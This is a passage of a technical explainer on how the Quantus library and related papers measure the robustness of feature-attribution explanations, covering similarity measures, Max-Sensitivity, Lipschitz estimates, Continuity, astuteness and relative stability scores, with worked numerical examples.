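Taking absolute values does not by itself correct for differences in scale, and it also makes the correlations insensitive to changes of sign. If (4, −3, 1, 0) becomes (4, 3, 1, 0), the Spearman correlation between the two is 0.4 with the signs and 1 without them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports Spearman correlations both with and without absolute values, so readers can see how much the signs contribute.

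### A parameter whose name can mislead

Users choose the comparison function with the `similarity_func` parameter. The default for Max-Sensitivity, `difference`, returns larger numbers when explanations are less alike, while the correlations and SSIM in the same module do the opposite. The documentation does not make clear whether `cosine` returns the similarity or one minus the similarity. Comparing an array with itself shows which, because the result is 1 for a similarity and 0 for a distance.

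The parameter accepts any function, but Quantus always takes the largest result for Max-Sensitivity and labels lower scores as better. Suppose a user passes Spearman correlation and, for simplicity, leaves out the norms:

| Attribution method | Correlations for three noisy copies | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Unstable | 0.30, 0.10, −0.20 | 0.30 |

The unstable method scores lower, so it appears better. The maximum also comes from the noisy copy whose explanation changed least, so the metric measures the best case instead of the worst. A perfectly stable method would score 1, the worst possible result. With 200 samples, a method that returned new random numbers each time for a 224 by 224 heatmap would score about 0.01 and look almost ideal.

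Restoring the norms would not help, because the Frobenius norm of a single number is its absolute value, so a correlation of −0.8 would count the same as 0.8. A user who wants Max-Sensitivity based on ranks can supply a function that returns one minus the correlation, and norms that leave this number unchanged. For the two methods above, the maxima would then be 0.15 and 1.20, in the right order.

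The parameter is flexible because other Quantus metrics need correlations. In the library's ImageNet tutorial, Quantus uses the same parameter to pass Pearson correlation to a faithfulness metric. For that metric, a high correlation between the importance values and the changes in the model's output is a good result. DFKI avoids ambiguity about whether a high score is good by converting every distance so that higher numbers always mean more agreement.

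### Overlap of the most important features

Many studies use a measure that the Quantus module does not include. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared explanations before and after perturbation using Spearman correlation and top-k intersection. If S(u) is the set of the k features with the highest values in u, the share of these features that the two explanations have in common is

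$$\frac{|S(u)\cap S(v)|}{k} .$$

Ghorbani and colleagues reasoned that in many settings people care only about the most important features. Their experiments used absolute importance values that added up to one, and their paper illustrates its image results using the 1,000 most important pixels.

Rank correlations can score the same pair of explanations very differently from top-k overlap because they count every feature, including thousands of pixels with almost no importance. Suppose the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 heatmap keep their exact order while noise shuffles the other 49,176. The top-1,000 overlap is 100 percent, but the Spearman correlation is about 0.06.

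*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment on synthetic vehicle data. The experiment randomly resampled the dataset's rows 100 times and compared the resulting importance rankings. The Kendall correlation was 0.22 across all features, but the top eight features were the same every time, and the correlation among those eight was 0.98. Someone who read only the top of the list would call these explanations very stable. The experiment perturbed the dataset rather than a single input, but the problem for a robustness score is the same.

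Top-k overlap gives the first and the k-th feature equal weight, is unaffected by reordering within the top k, and can change sharply when two features near the cut-off swap places. For a and c, the overlap is 1 when k is 2 and 0.67 when k is 3. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares explanations between pairs of models, therefore repeats its analysis for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of features. The score expected by chance also depends on k. Two unrelated heatmaps share about 20 percent of their top-20-percent pixels, but only about 2 percent of their top 1,000 if each has 50,176 pixels.

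Papers also divide the overlap by different totals. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses intersection over union, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in at least one of the two top-20-percent sets. This gives 0.5 where top-k intersection gives 0.67, so readers need to know which formula a paper uses before comparing scores.

Rank-biased overlap gives the top ranks more weight without ignoring the rest. It computes the overlap for the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on, and gives later steps less weight. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weight declines. Burger, Chen and Le tested the measure in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) on 50,000 reorderings of 50 features. Rank-biased overlap varied smoothly, whereas the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of the reorderings. A correlation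 would do this if the scoring set negative values to zero, since about half of random orderings correlate negatively with the original.

### Different measures on the same explanations

These differences change results in practice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to medical images. They compared the explanation heatmaps from before and after using Euclidean distance, SSIM and a new measure, Convolution Density Agreement. The new measure averages importance over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales each map to add up to one, and compares the maps as probability distributions. A small shift of a highlighted region therefore changes the score less than it would in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

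The results for images of skin lesions cover four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer type of image model. With three kinds of corruption, there are twelve comparisons for each type. Counting which attribution method scored better in each one gives the following:

| Methods compared | Convolution Density Agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad, on convolutional networks | Grad-CAM++ in 12 | Grad-CAM++ in 7, SmoothGrad in 5 | SmoothGrad in 11, Grad-CAM++ in 1 |
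| LibraGrad and AttnLRP, on vision transformers | LibraGrad in 12 | AttnLRP in 9, LibraGrad in 3 | AttnLRP in 12 |

For the transformers, replacing one measure with another changes the winner in every case. JPEG compression and speckle noise lowered the models' accuracy, from 0.93 to 0.72 for one transformer, so some of the changes in the explanations may be justified. But the winner also changes with reduced contrast, which hardly lowered accuracy.

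Scale may explain part of this. Grad-CAM++ draws broad regions in which many pixels have high values, and its Euclidean distances range from 9 to 65, while SmoothGrad's distances range only from 5 to 10. Repetto and colleagues conclude that users should evaluate robustness with several measures. Quantus users can also check whether a difference in Euclidean distance remains after dividing by the size of the original explanation.

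Text explanations show an even wider spread. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, altered two words in a patient's description of heartburn, changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME still ranked "heartburn" first, but the order of the other words changed. The measures gave these similarities for the same pair of explanations:

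| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index, weighted by importance | 0.90 |
| Rank-biased overlap (parameter 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | 0.72 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.50 |
| Kendall, as defined in the paper | 0.10 |

The Jaccard index is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either. Spearman's footrule is the total number of places the words have moved. Weighting the words by importance raises the Jaccard index because "heartburn", which did not change, has about three times the weight of the next word.

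The low Kendall figure is weak evidence about the Kendall correlation in Quantus, because the paper's formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the first word in a list of 20 moves to the end and the others keep their order, every position changes and the similarity is 0, but the Kendall correlation is 0.8. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses a third definition, the proportion of feature pairs in the same order. For a and c, the position-based similarity is 0.50, the Kendall correlation is 0.67 and the proportion of pairs in the same order is 0.83.

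Burger and colleagues also tested how often they could find word replacements that pushed the similarity below a threshold without changing the predicted class. They ran batches of 50 attempts for each of nine measures and four thresholds. On descriptions of symptoms, at a 50 percent threshold, the success rate was 100 percent for their Kendall measure, 98 percent for Jaccard, 92 percent for Spearman's footrule, 24 percent for rank-biased overlap with a parameter of 0.5, and 2 percent for weighted Jaccard. They attribute the Kendall result mostly to LIME's randomness, which changes some positions even when no words are replaced.

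Each measure guided its own search, so these rates come from different explanations. A similarity of 50 percent also represents different amounts of change depending on the measure. The experiment still shows how a researcher could describe LIME as extremely fragile or almost unbreakable by choosing the measure.

### Which measures match human judgement

If people will read the heatmaps, a good similarity measure should arguably show a large change when people would see one. Researchers often recommend SSIM for this reason, but *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) notes that SSIM was originally designed to assess quality loss in digital images. A measure that predicts whether a photograph looks degraded may not predict whether people would read two heatmaps as the same explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses SSIM alongside other measures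 and calls measuring human visual perception an open research area.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) offers some evidence for cosine similarity. The researchers showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. One group of 46 people also saw a heatmap explaining the classifier's choice. Other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label. The researchers then predicted the first group's answers from how closely the heatmap matched the drawings.

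Predictions based on cosine similarity had a mean squared error 0.005 lower than those based on Manhattan distance (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.010). Yang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is closer to how people compare things, whereas Manhattan distance works on pixels too small to mean anything to a viewer. However, their cosine formula also compares the maps pixel by pixel. Its advantage may come from ignoring overall brightness, if people mainly notice where a heatmap is bright relative to the rest.

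The way an explanation is displayed also affects how people judge it. A user study in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found that people judged explanations differently when they saw heatmaps, contours or all-or-nothing masks. People were also more likely to say an explanation matched the image when most of its values were close to either the minimum or the maximum. The functions in Quantus receive only the importance values, so they cannot account for colours or contours. Neither experiment asked people to compare a heatmap with its perturbed version, which is the judgement a robustness metric would need to match.

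## Metrics that measure how far the explanation moves: Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity and Continuity

The Local Lipschitz Estimate, Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity all score the distance between e(x) and e(x'), and a lower score means a more stable explanation. They differ in whether they divide that distance by the change in the input and in whether they keep the largest result or the average. Continuity instead moves an image in small steps and records how the explanation changes.

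### Ratio or difference

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant L times the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied this idea to explanations. They argued that an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant nearby. They used a local version because very different inputs have no reason to share an explanation. For an input x, the estimate is the largest ratio for any x' within a small distance ε:

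$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

A result of 5 means that, for at least one nearby input, the explanation moved five times as far as the input did.

Small changes make no sense for some data, such as a column that records home ownership as 0 or 1. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict x' to real examples in the test set within ε of x. This avoids artificial inputs, but an unusual input may have no neighbours for comparison.

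Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. In symbols, their max-sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x)-e(x')\|.$$

Avg-Sensitivity takes the mean instead. Quantus also credits this metric to Yeh and colleagues, and lists a 2020 paper by Umang Bhatt and colleagues.

If the ratio never exceeds L within the radius, the difference cannot exceed L times r. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also states that a Lipschitz attribution has bounded max-sensitivity for every radius. The reverse is false, because an explanation can jump by a limited amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

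Neither kind of score has a threshold for calling an explanation robust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their estimate is ideal and use it only to compare attribution methods. They also call the ratio unitless, which is true only if the explanation and the input have the same units.

Metrics with the same name can also have different formulas. *FRInGe* (2026) and the evaluation library BEExAI both divide "Max Sensitivity" by the size of the noise. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, define average sensitivity as an average of ratios. By the definitions above, all three are Lipschitz-type scores, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing them with a score from Yeh and colleagues.

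### One function, three scores

A simple example uses the model f = x₁² + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1) and two perturbations, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The gradient explanation is (2x₁, 3), and gradient times input is (2x₁², 3x₂). Both equal (2, 3) at the original input.

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation at (1.1, 1) | (2.2, 3) | (2.42, 3) |
| Explanation at (1, 1.1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3.3) |
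| Changes in the explanation | 0.2 and 0 | 0.42 and 0.3 |
| Max-sensitivity, undivided | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Average sensitivity, undivided | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 2 | 4.2 |

The gradient scores better on all three metrics, but gradient times input is not wrong. When x₂ rises to 1.1, the model's output rises by 0.3, and the attribution that gradient times input gives x₂ rises by the same amount. The gradient stays the same because the output still rises by 3 per unit of x₂.

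Doubling the perturbations changes the gradient by 0.4 and gradient times input by 0.88 at (1.2, 1). Both maxima roughly double, but the Lipschitz estimates, 2 and 4.4, barely change. A sensitivity score therefore means little without its noise range, while a Lipschitz estimate depends less on that range if the explanation changes smoothly.

The perturbation that changes the explanation most can also have a smaller ratio. If both features rise by 0.1, gradient times input changes by 0.516, more than in either test above. But the input also moves farther, by 0.141, so the ratio is only 3.65. Yeh and colleagues' experiments limit the change to each feature separately, as does uniform noise in Quantus. Under a limit of ±0.1 per feature, the true max-sensitivity of gradient times input is 0.516, which neither perturbation in the table reaches.

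### The divisor in Quantus

Unlike Yeh and colleagues' formula, the sensitivity metrics in Quantus have a divisor. Users can set two norms, `norm_numerator` and `norm_denominator`, which both default to the Frobenius norm. The numerator is the change in the explanation. The Quantus documentation describes `norm_denominator` only as a function for "norm calculations on the denominator" and doesn't specify which array it receives.

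The choice changes the number considerably. In the worked example, the gradient's largest change of 0.2 could become any of the following:

| Array in the denominator | Its norm | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Yeh and colleagues) | – | 0.2 |
| The noise | 0.1 | 2 |
| The original input | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| The original explanation | 3.61 | 0.055 |

Dividing by the norm of the original input would not change how attribution methods rank on a given image, because the divisor would be the same for every method. It would affect averages over many images, since a dark image with small pixel values would get a higher score than a bright one for the same change in the explanation. Dividing by the size of the noise would turn Max-Sensitivity into a Lipschitz estimate. Dividing by the original explanation, as MindSpore does, could reverse the ranking of two methods.

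Because `norm_denominator` accepts any function, a user can find out in a single run which of these arrays Quantus uses by passing a function that prints the array it receives. A function that always returns 1 leaves the change undivided, which is safer for comparisons with published sensitivities. With the default divisor, a Max-Sensitivity of 0.41, such as the one for saliency on the library's first project page, does not mean that the explanation moved a distance of 0.41.

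### Why random samples miss the worst case

The Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity each take a maximum over random samples, so the result cannot exceed the true maximum but can underestimate it. The size of the underestimate can depend on the number of features. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), which evaluates attribution methods for climate science, describes both the Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity as approximations from random samples.

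Imagine an explanation that changes most when every feature moves in one particular direction, some up and others down, and suppose that the change is the sum of all the movements in those directions. With noise of ±0.2 per feature, the worst perturbation moves all d features by the full 0.2 and changes the explanation by 0.2d. In random noise, most of the movements cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.115√d, and when there are many features, the largest of 200 sums is typically about three times that. The share of the worst case that 200 samples find is then roughly

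$$\frac{3\times 0.115\sqrt d}{0.2\,d}\approx\frac{1.7}{\sqrt d}.$$

| Input | Number of features | Share of the worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Two-column table | 2 | 94 percent (exact calculation) |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 6 percent |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.4 percent |

More samples hardly help. With 20,000 samples instead of 200, the share for an MNIST digit rises only from about 6 to 9 percent.

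This is a deliberately hard case. If an explanation reacts mainly to a single pixel, at least one of 200 draws will almost certainly move that pixel by nearly the full 0.2, and the estimate will be close to the true maximum. This difference can affect method rankings, because random noise may come close to the worst case for one attribution method and miss nearly all of it for another, making the second look more stable than it is.

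Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next point to test. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most attribution methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. The result is still a lower bound on the true maximum, but it should usually be higher than what a random search would find with the same number of evaluations. A Lipschitz estimate from random noise in Quantus is therefore not directly comparable with one from the original paper.

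The maximum sometimes has a provable upper bound. Yeh and colleagues show that, for gradient explanations, max-sensitivity is at most L times the radius r, where L is an upper bound on the model's curvature (how fast its gradient can change). In the worked example, the gradient changes by at most 2 per unit of input, so with a radius of 0.1, max-sensitivity is at most 0.2. The value in the table is already 0.2, so further search could not find a larger one.

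Trained networks rarely allow such a simple calculation. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) proposes upper limits on attribution differences for trained models, with and without requiring the predicted class to stay the same. It describes itself as the first attempt at such a limit. When the input change is bounded by Euclidean distance, its method starts from a linear approximation of how the attribution changes, which is likely to be more accurate for small perturbations. Together with a sampled maximum, such an upper limit would give a range for the true maximum.

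### When the gradient jumps

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Its gradient is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Suppose a model consists of a single ReLU and the explanation is its gradient. Between the inputs −0.001 and 0.001, the explanation changes by 1 and the input by 0.002, a ratio of 500. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer to 0, while max-sensitivity, which doesn't divide by the change in input, stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues leave out the division partly because the change in the explanation then stays finite as long as the explanation's values do.

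The same thing happens in larger models whose output barely changes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) gives an example in which one ReLU is subtracted from another:

$$s(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x).$$

The vector w₂ is a copy of w₁ with many entries set to zero. For example, suppose w₁ is (1, 1, 1, 1) and w₂ is (1, 0, 0, 0). At the input (0.01, 1, 1, 1), both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (0, 1, 1, 1). At (−0.01, 1, 1, 1), the second ReLU is off and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1). The first feature goes from having no importance to being as important as each of the others, while the output falls only from 3 to 2.99. The ratio is 50, and it would be 500 if the first feature moved between 0.001 and −0.001.

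Quantus will still return an ordinary-looking number for such a model, because none of the sampled perturbations is infinitely small. Uniform noise of ±0.2 moves an MNIST digit by a distance of about 3.2, so a jump of size 1 contributes at most 0.31 to the ratio. With noise of ±0.02, the same jump could contribute 3.1. As the noise range shrinks, the Lipschitz estimate for a smoothly changing explanation would settle near a fixed value, so jumps are a likely cause if it rises steeply instead.

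Averaging gradients over noisy copies removes the jump. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, have a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L=\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma},$$

where ∇f_max is the largest size of the model's gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of features does not appear in the formula. For the single ReLU and a σ of 0.2, the limit is 2.5. The SmoothGrad value rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its steepest slope is 2.0. This result concerns the exact average over all possible noise. A program that averages 50 gradients and reuses the same noise still produces jumps, although each is only a fiftieth of the size.

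Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but Simpson and colleagues cite a finding that it can fail to be Lipschitz. It is Lipschitz if the model's gradient is, a condition that ReLU networks do not generally meet.

### What the founding experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods, with ε set to 0.1. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on several standard tabular datasets. They applied only LIME and SHAP to these models, since the other methods need gradients or values inside a network. One pair of nearly identical rows from a dataset of Boston house prices received considerably different explanations.

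These results probably don't reflect the attribution methods alone. A random forest's output changes in steps, so two nearly identical inputs can get different predictions. The paper's introduction to robustness assumes that the prediction hardly changes, and DFKI's catalogue lists the metric among those that require an unchanged prediction, but the formula includes no such condition.

Their image experiments separate changes in the explanation from changes in the model's output more clearly. They added Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit, and the network's probability for the predicted class barely changed. The explanations varied considerably, especially for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. On ImageNet, the search found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looked almost identical to the original. The network gave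 the correct breed a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the saliency map was very different.

The paper concludes that LIME and similar methods, which explain a model by altering its inputs, tend to be less stable than gradient-based methods. The difference in search size strengthens this conclusion for LIME, because its search used only 40 evaluations and so was less likely to find a bad case than a search with 200. The evidence for large photographs is weaker because the calculation took so long that the researchers ran it for only a few images.

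Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to a norm of 1, then measured max-sensitivity on 50 images per dataset, with 50 random perturbations of up to ±0.1 per pixel. The scores below are for explanations multiplied by the input. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Square Removal is the paper's own method, which fits the importance values to the effect of removing square patches.

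| Attribution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | – |
| Square Removal | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

The rescaling makes these numbers easier to interpret than most robustness scores. If the norm is Euclidean, the paper's default, identical explanations have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 2. A distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so explanations with a cosine similarity of 0 are about 1.41 apart. The gradient's distance of 0.56 on MNIST corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.84, and its 1.16 on ImageNet to about 0.33. Slight noise in each pixel made many of the ImageNet explanations mostly different from the originals.

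The ranking also depends on the dataset. Square Removal is the most stable method on MNIST and the least stable on ImageNet, and KernelSHAP has no ImageNet score because it produced only random noise on images of that size. Multiplying the gradient by the input lowers its MNIST score from 0.86 to 0.56, perhaps because most MNIST pixels are black and multiplying by a value near zero removes much of the variation there. In the worked function, however, the same multiplication made the explanation less stable. Applying SmoothGrad lowered most of the scores.

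The paper also compares an ordinary MNIST network with one trained adversarially, that is, on inputs altered to mislead it. KernelSHAP's score was 0.35 on the ordinary network and 0.23 on the adversarially trained one, and Square Removal's fell from 0.24 to 0.11, so the score depends on the model as well as the attribution method. The reported drop for the gradient, from 2.32 to 0.21, is less reliable. Two explanations with a norm of 1 can't be more than 2 apart, and the main results list 0.56 for the gradient on ordinary MNIST, so the 2.32 probably comes from a different scaling.

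### The Continuity Test returns curves

Continuity is based on the idea from Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations. Yeh and colleagues report that Montavon et al. found gradient-based explanations can change abruptly, while a form of layer-wise relevance propagation can give continuous ones. This method passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

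Quantus tests this by shifting an image step by step. At each step it recomputes the explanation, adds up the importance values within each patch of a grid, and records the model's output. The result is a curve for every patch and one for the output, whereas the other metrics return one number per input.

The following invented example has an object that moves from a left patch to a right patch while the model's output stays almost constant:

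| Shift in pixels | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Method A, left patch | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Method A, right patch | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Method B, left patch | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B, right patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both methods start and finish with all the importance on the object. Method A moves it gradually, while method B moves all of it between two neighbouring steps, although the output hardly changes. A score based only on the first and last positions would not show this difference.

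Max pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window, can cause such jumps. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* illustrates this with a model that outputs the larger of w₁·x and w₂·x. Its gradient is w₁ or w₂, depending on which value is larger. When the two values are nearly equal, a slight shift of the image can switch the entire explanation from one vector to the other.

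The curves are harder to interpret than a single score. A patch's importance should change when an object enters or leaves it, so a flat curve is not necessarily good. Summing a patch's values also hides any rearrangement within it. If the model's output drops sharply at some step, a sharp change in the explanation may be justified.

A user who wants to rank attribution methods therefore has to choose how to summarise the curves. One option is the largest change between neighbouring steps, which is 2.5 for method A and 10 for method B, but this value depends on the step size and the units of the explanation. Some patches can also lack a curve, so it helps to check for missing values before computing anything from the results. In the ImageNet tutorial from Quantus, the output has entries for 16 patches, but only 4 contain any values.

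### Proposals for bounded scores

A Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit, so a value of 40 alone is not enough to tell whether a method is bad or merely uses large numbers. Simpson and colleagues object to this, and also that the estimate and average sensitivity describe one input at a time. They want a score with fixed limits that covers a whole dataset, does not depend on which other attribution methods are in the comparison, and needs few settings.

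They reject a rescaling by Bommer and colleagues because each method's rescaled score depends on the other methods in the comparison. The rescaling divides the best score in the comparison by each method's score, so the best method gets 1. In the worked example, the gradient would get 1 and gradient times input would get 0.2/0.42, or about 0.48. If someone added a third method with a max-sensitivity of 0.05, the gradient would drop from 1 to 0.25 without any change in its explanations.

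Yeh and colleagues' rescaling already keeps max-sensitivity between 0 and 2, whatever other methods a researcher tests, because it gives every explanation a norm of 1. However, the rescaled score ignores changes in an explanation's overall size.

#### Astuteness

Another approach counts how often explanations are stable. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proposes astuteness, the probability that two inputs no more than r apart have explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs:

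$$A_{r,\lambda}=P\big(\|e(x)-e(x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\big).$$

Astuteness lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. It uses pairs of real inputs from the dataset instead of artificial noise. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of λ. In the worked example, the ratios are 2 and 0 for the gradient, and 4.2 and 3 for gradient times input. If λ is 3, both of the gradient's ratios pass, but only one of the ratios for gradient times input does. If λ is 5, all four ratios pass and the methods tie.

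The paper also proves that if a model's output usually changes by no more than L times the Euclidean distance between two inputs, its SHAP explanations usually change by no more than 2√d·L times that distance. For an MNIST digit, the multiplier is 56L. This guarantee supports the claim that smoother models have more stable explanations, but it is too loose to predict an actual score. Simpson and colleagues prove similar guarantees for Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. These three guarantees depend on the smallest distance between any two inputs, so a single pair of near-duplicates in the dataset makes them almost useless.

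#### Normalised astuteness

To avoid choosing λ, Simpson and colleagues increase it from 0 until astuteness reaches 1, rescale the λ axis to run from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve. They call the result normalised astuteness and interpret a value of 1 as perfect robustness.

The area has a simple formula. Astuteness at a given λ is the share of pairs whose ratio is at most λ, and the curve reaches 1 at the largest ratio. The area is therefore

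$$1-\frac{\text{mean ratio}}{\text{largest ratio}}.$$

This measures how far the worst pair stands out from the rest, but not how large the ratios are. Suppose one attribution method has a ratio of 0.01 for every pair of inputs. Its normalised astuteness is 0, the worst possible result. Another method has a ratio of 1 for 99 pairs and 100 for the last pair, which gives a mean of 1.99 and an almost perfect score of 0.98, even though the method is at least a hundred times less stable on every pair.

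The published results show the same loss of information. On XOR, a toy classification problem with two features, the mean Lipschitz estimate was 1.1952 for Integrated Gradients and 0.0414 for SHAP, a 29-fold difference, but their normalised astuteness was much closer, at 0.6969 and 0.7819. The paper's text gives different values for the same comparison, 0.7943 and 0.9895. SHAP's mean average sensitivity was 0.7564, much higher than its mean Lipschitz estimate. This is inconsistent with the paper's definitions, under which average sensitivity is an average of ratios and the Lipschitz estimate is their maximum.

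On MNIST, SHAP scored between 0.95 and 0.97 across four networks, while LIME and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.67 and 0.76. These scores are a poor measure of how explanations respond to slight perturbations. Simpson and colleagues set r to the median distance between inputs in the dataset, so about half of all pairs count as "close". On MNIST, many such pairs are likely to be images of different digits, which ought to have different explanations.

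#### Stable rank

Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large networks. Simpson and colleagues therefore also propose a substitute that is faster to compute, the stable rank of the values that a layer produces for the training inputs, which roughly measures how many directions those values vary in. They expect a higher stable rank to go with less stable explanations.

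The evidence is three pairs of networks. On XOR, a network with a smooth activation function had a lower stable rank than a ReLU network (1.15 compared with 1.68) and higher normalised astuteness for Integrated Gradients (0.86 compared with 0.76). On MNIST, a four-layer network had a lower stable rank than a two-layer one (2.52 compared with 2.91). But in the paper's main comparison, Integrated Gradients scored slightly worse on the four-layer network (0.68 compared with 0.72), contrary to the proposal.

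Even if further tests supported stable rank, it could only help compare models. It is a property of the network, so every attribution method applied to that network would get the same value.

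## Metrics that take the model into account: the three relative stability scores and Consistency

Two perturbed inputs can be equally close to x but affect the model very differently. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that the Local Lipschitz Estimate ignores this, because it divides the change in the explanation only by the change in the input. They argue that an explanation should describe the model, and so should change when the model's behaviour changes. Two of their three relative stability scores therefore compare the change in the explanation with a change inside the network or in its output. Consistency, the last of the eight robustness metrics, uses the model's predictions without perturbing the input.

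### Same prediction, different behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has 100 hidden units and separates two classes of points. They perturbed test points slightly and looked at the copies that kept the original's predicted class. Some of these copies produced hidden values far from those of the original and close to those of the other class. A check for prediction changes would not exclude these copies, and a Lipschitz score would then penalize the attribution method for any change in the explanation.

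Whether the explanation should change in such a case depends on what it describes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes importance back through the hidden layers, so different hidden values are a good reason for a different explanation. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so if the hidden values change but the outputs around the input do not, any change in its explanation is real instability. The argument is therefore more convincing for changes in the output than for changes inside the network.

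*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) covers the three scores in its review of stability research. It also quotes a definition under which an explanation is stable if it changes very little when *unimportant* features vary slightly. This is another way to avoid penalising justified changes, but a user would need to know which features are unimportant before testing the explanations that are meant to identify them.

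### Three scores with the same numerator

All three scores have the form

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max(D,\ \epsilon_{\min})} .$$

The division inside the norm is feature by feature, so the numerator is the size of the relative changes in the importance values. The small constant ε_min stops the denominator from reaching zero. Only D differs between the scores:

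| Score | D | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Input Stability | ‖(x − x') / x‖ | Relative change in the input |
| Relative Representation Stability | ‖(L(x) − L(x')) / L(x)‖ | Relative change in the values L of a hidden layer |
| Relative Output Stability | ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ | Absolute change in the logits h |

Lower is better for all three relative stability scores. Agarwal and colleagues take the maximum only over perturbed copies that have the same predicted class as the original input. By default, Quantus instead drops the whole input if a perturbation changes the prediction.

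For example, if the model is f = x₁² + 3x₂ and the input is (1, 1), the single perturbation (0.1, 0) raises x₁ by 10 percent and the output from 4 to 4.21.

| | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation at (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Explanation at (1.1, 1) | (2.2, 3) | (2.42, 3) |
| Size of the relative change | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Relative Input Stability (divide by 0.1) | 1 | 2.1 |
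| Relative Output Stability (divide by 0.21) | 0.48 | 1 |

Dividing by the output change lowers both scores, but gradient times input is still 2.1 times as unstable as the gradient. With a single perturbation, this ratio cannot change, because the divisor D depends on the model and the inputs, not on the attribution method. A large output change therefore divides every method's score by the same amount, even if a method's explanation did not change at all.

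The choice of D can affect a method ranking only when there are several perturbations. In the following invented example, both perturbations change the input by the same amount, but only the first has much effect on the output:

| | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
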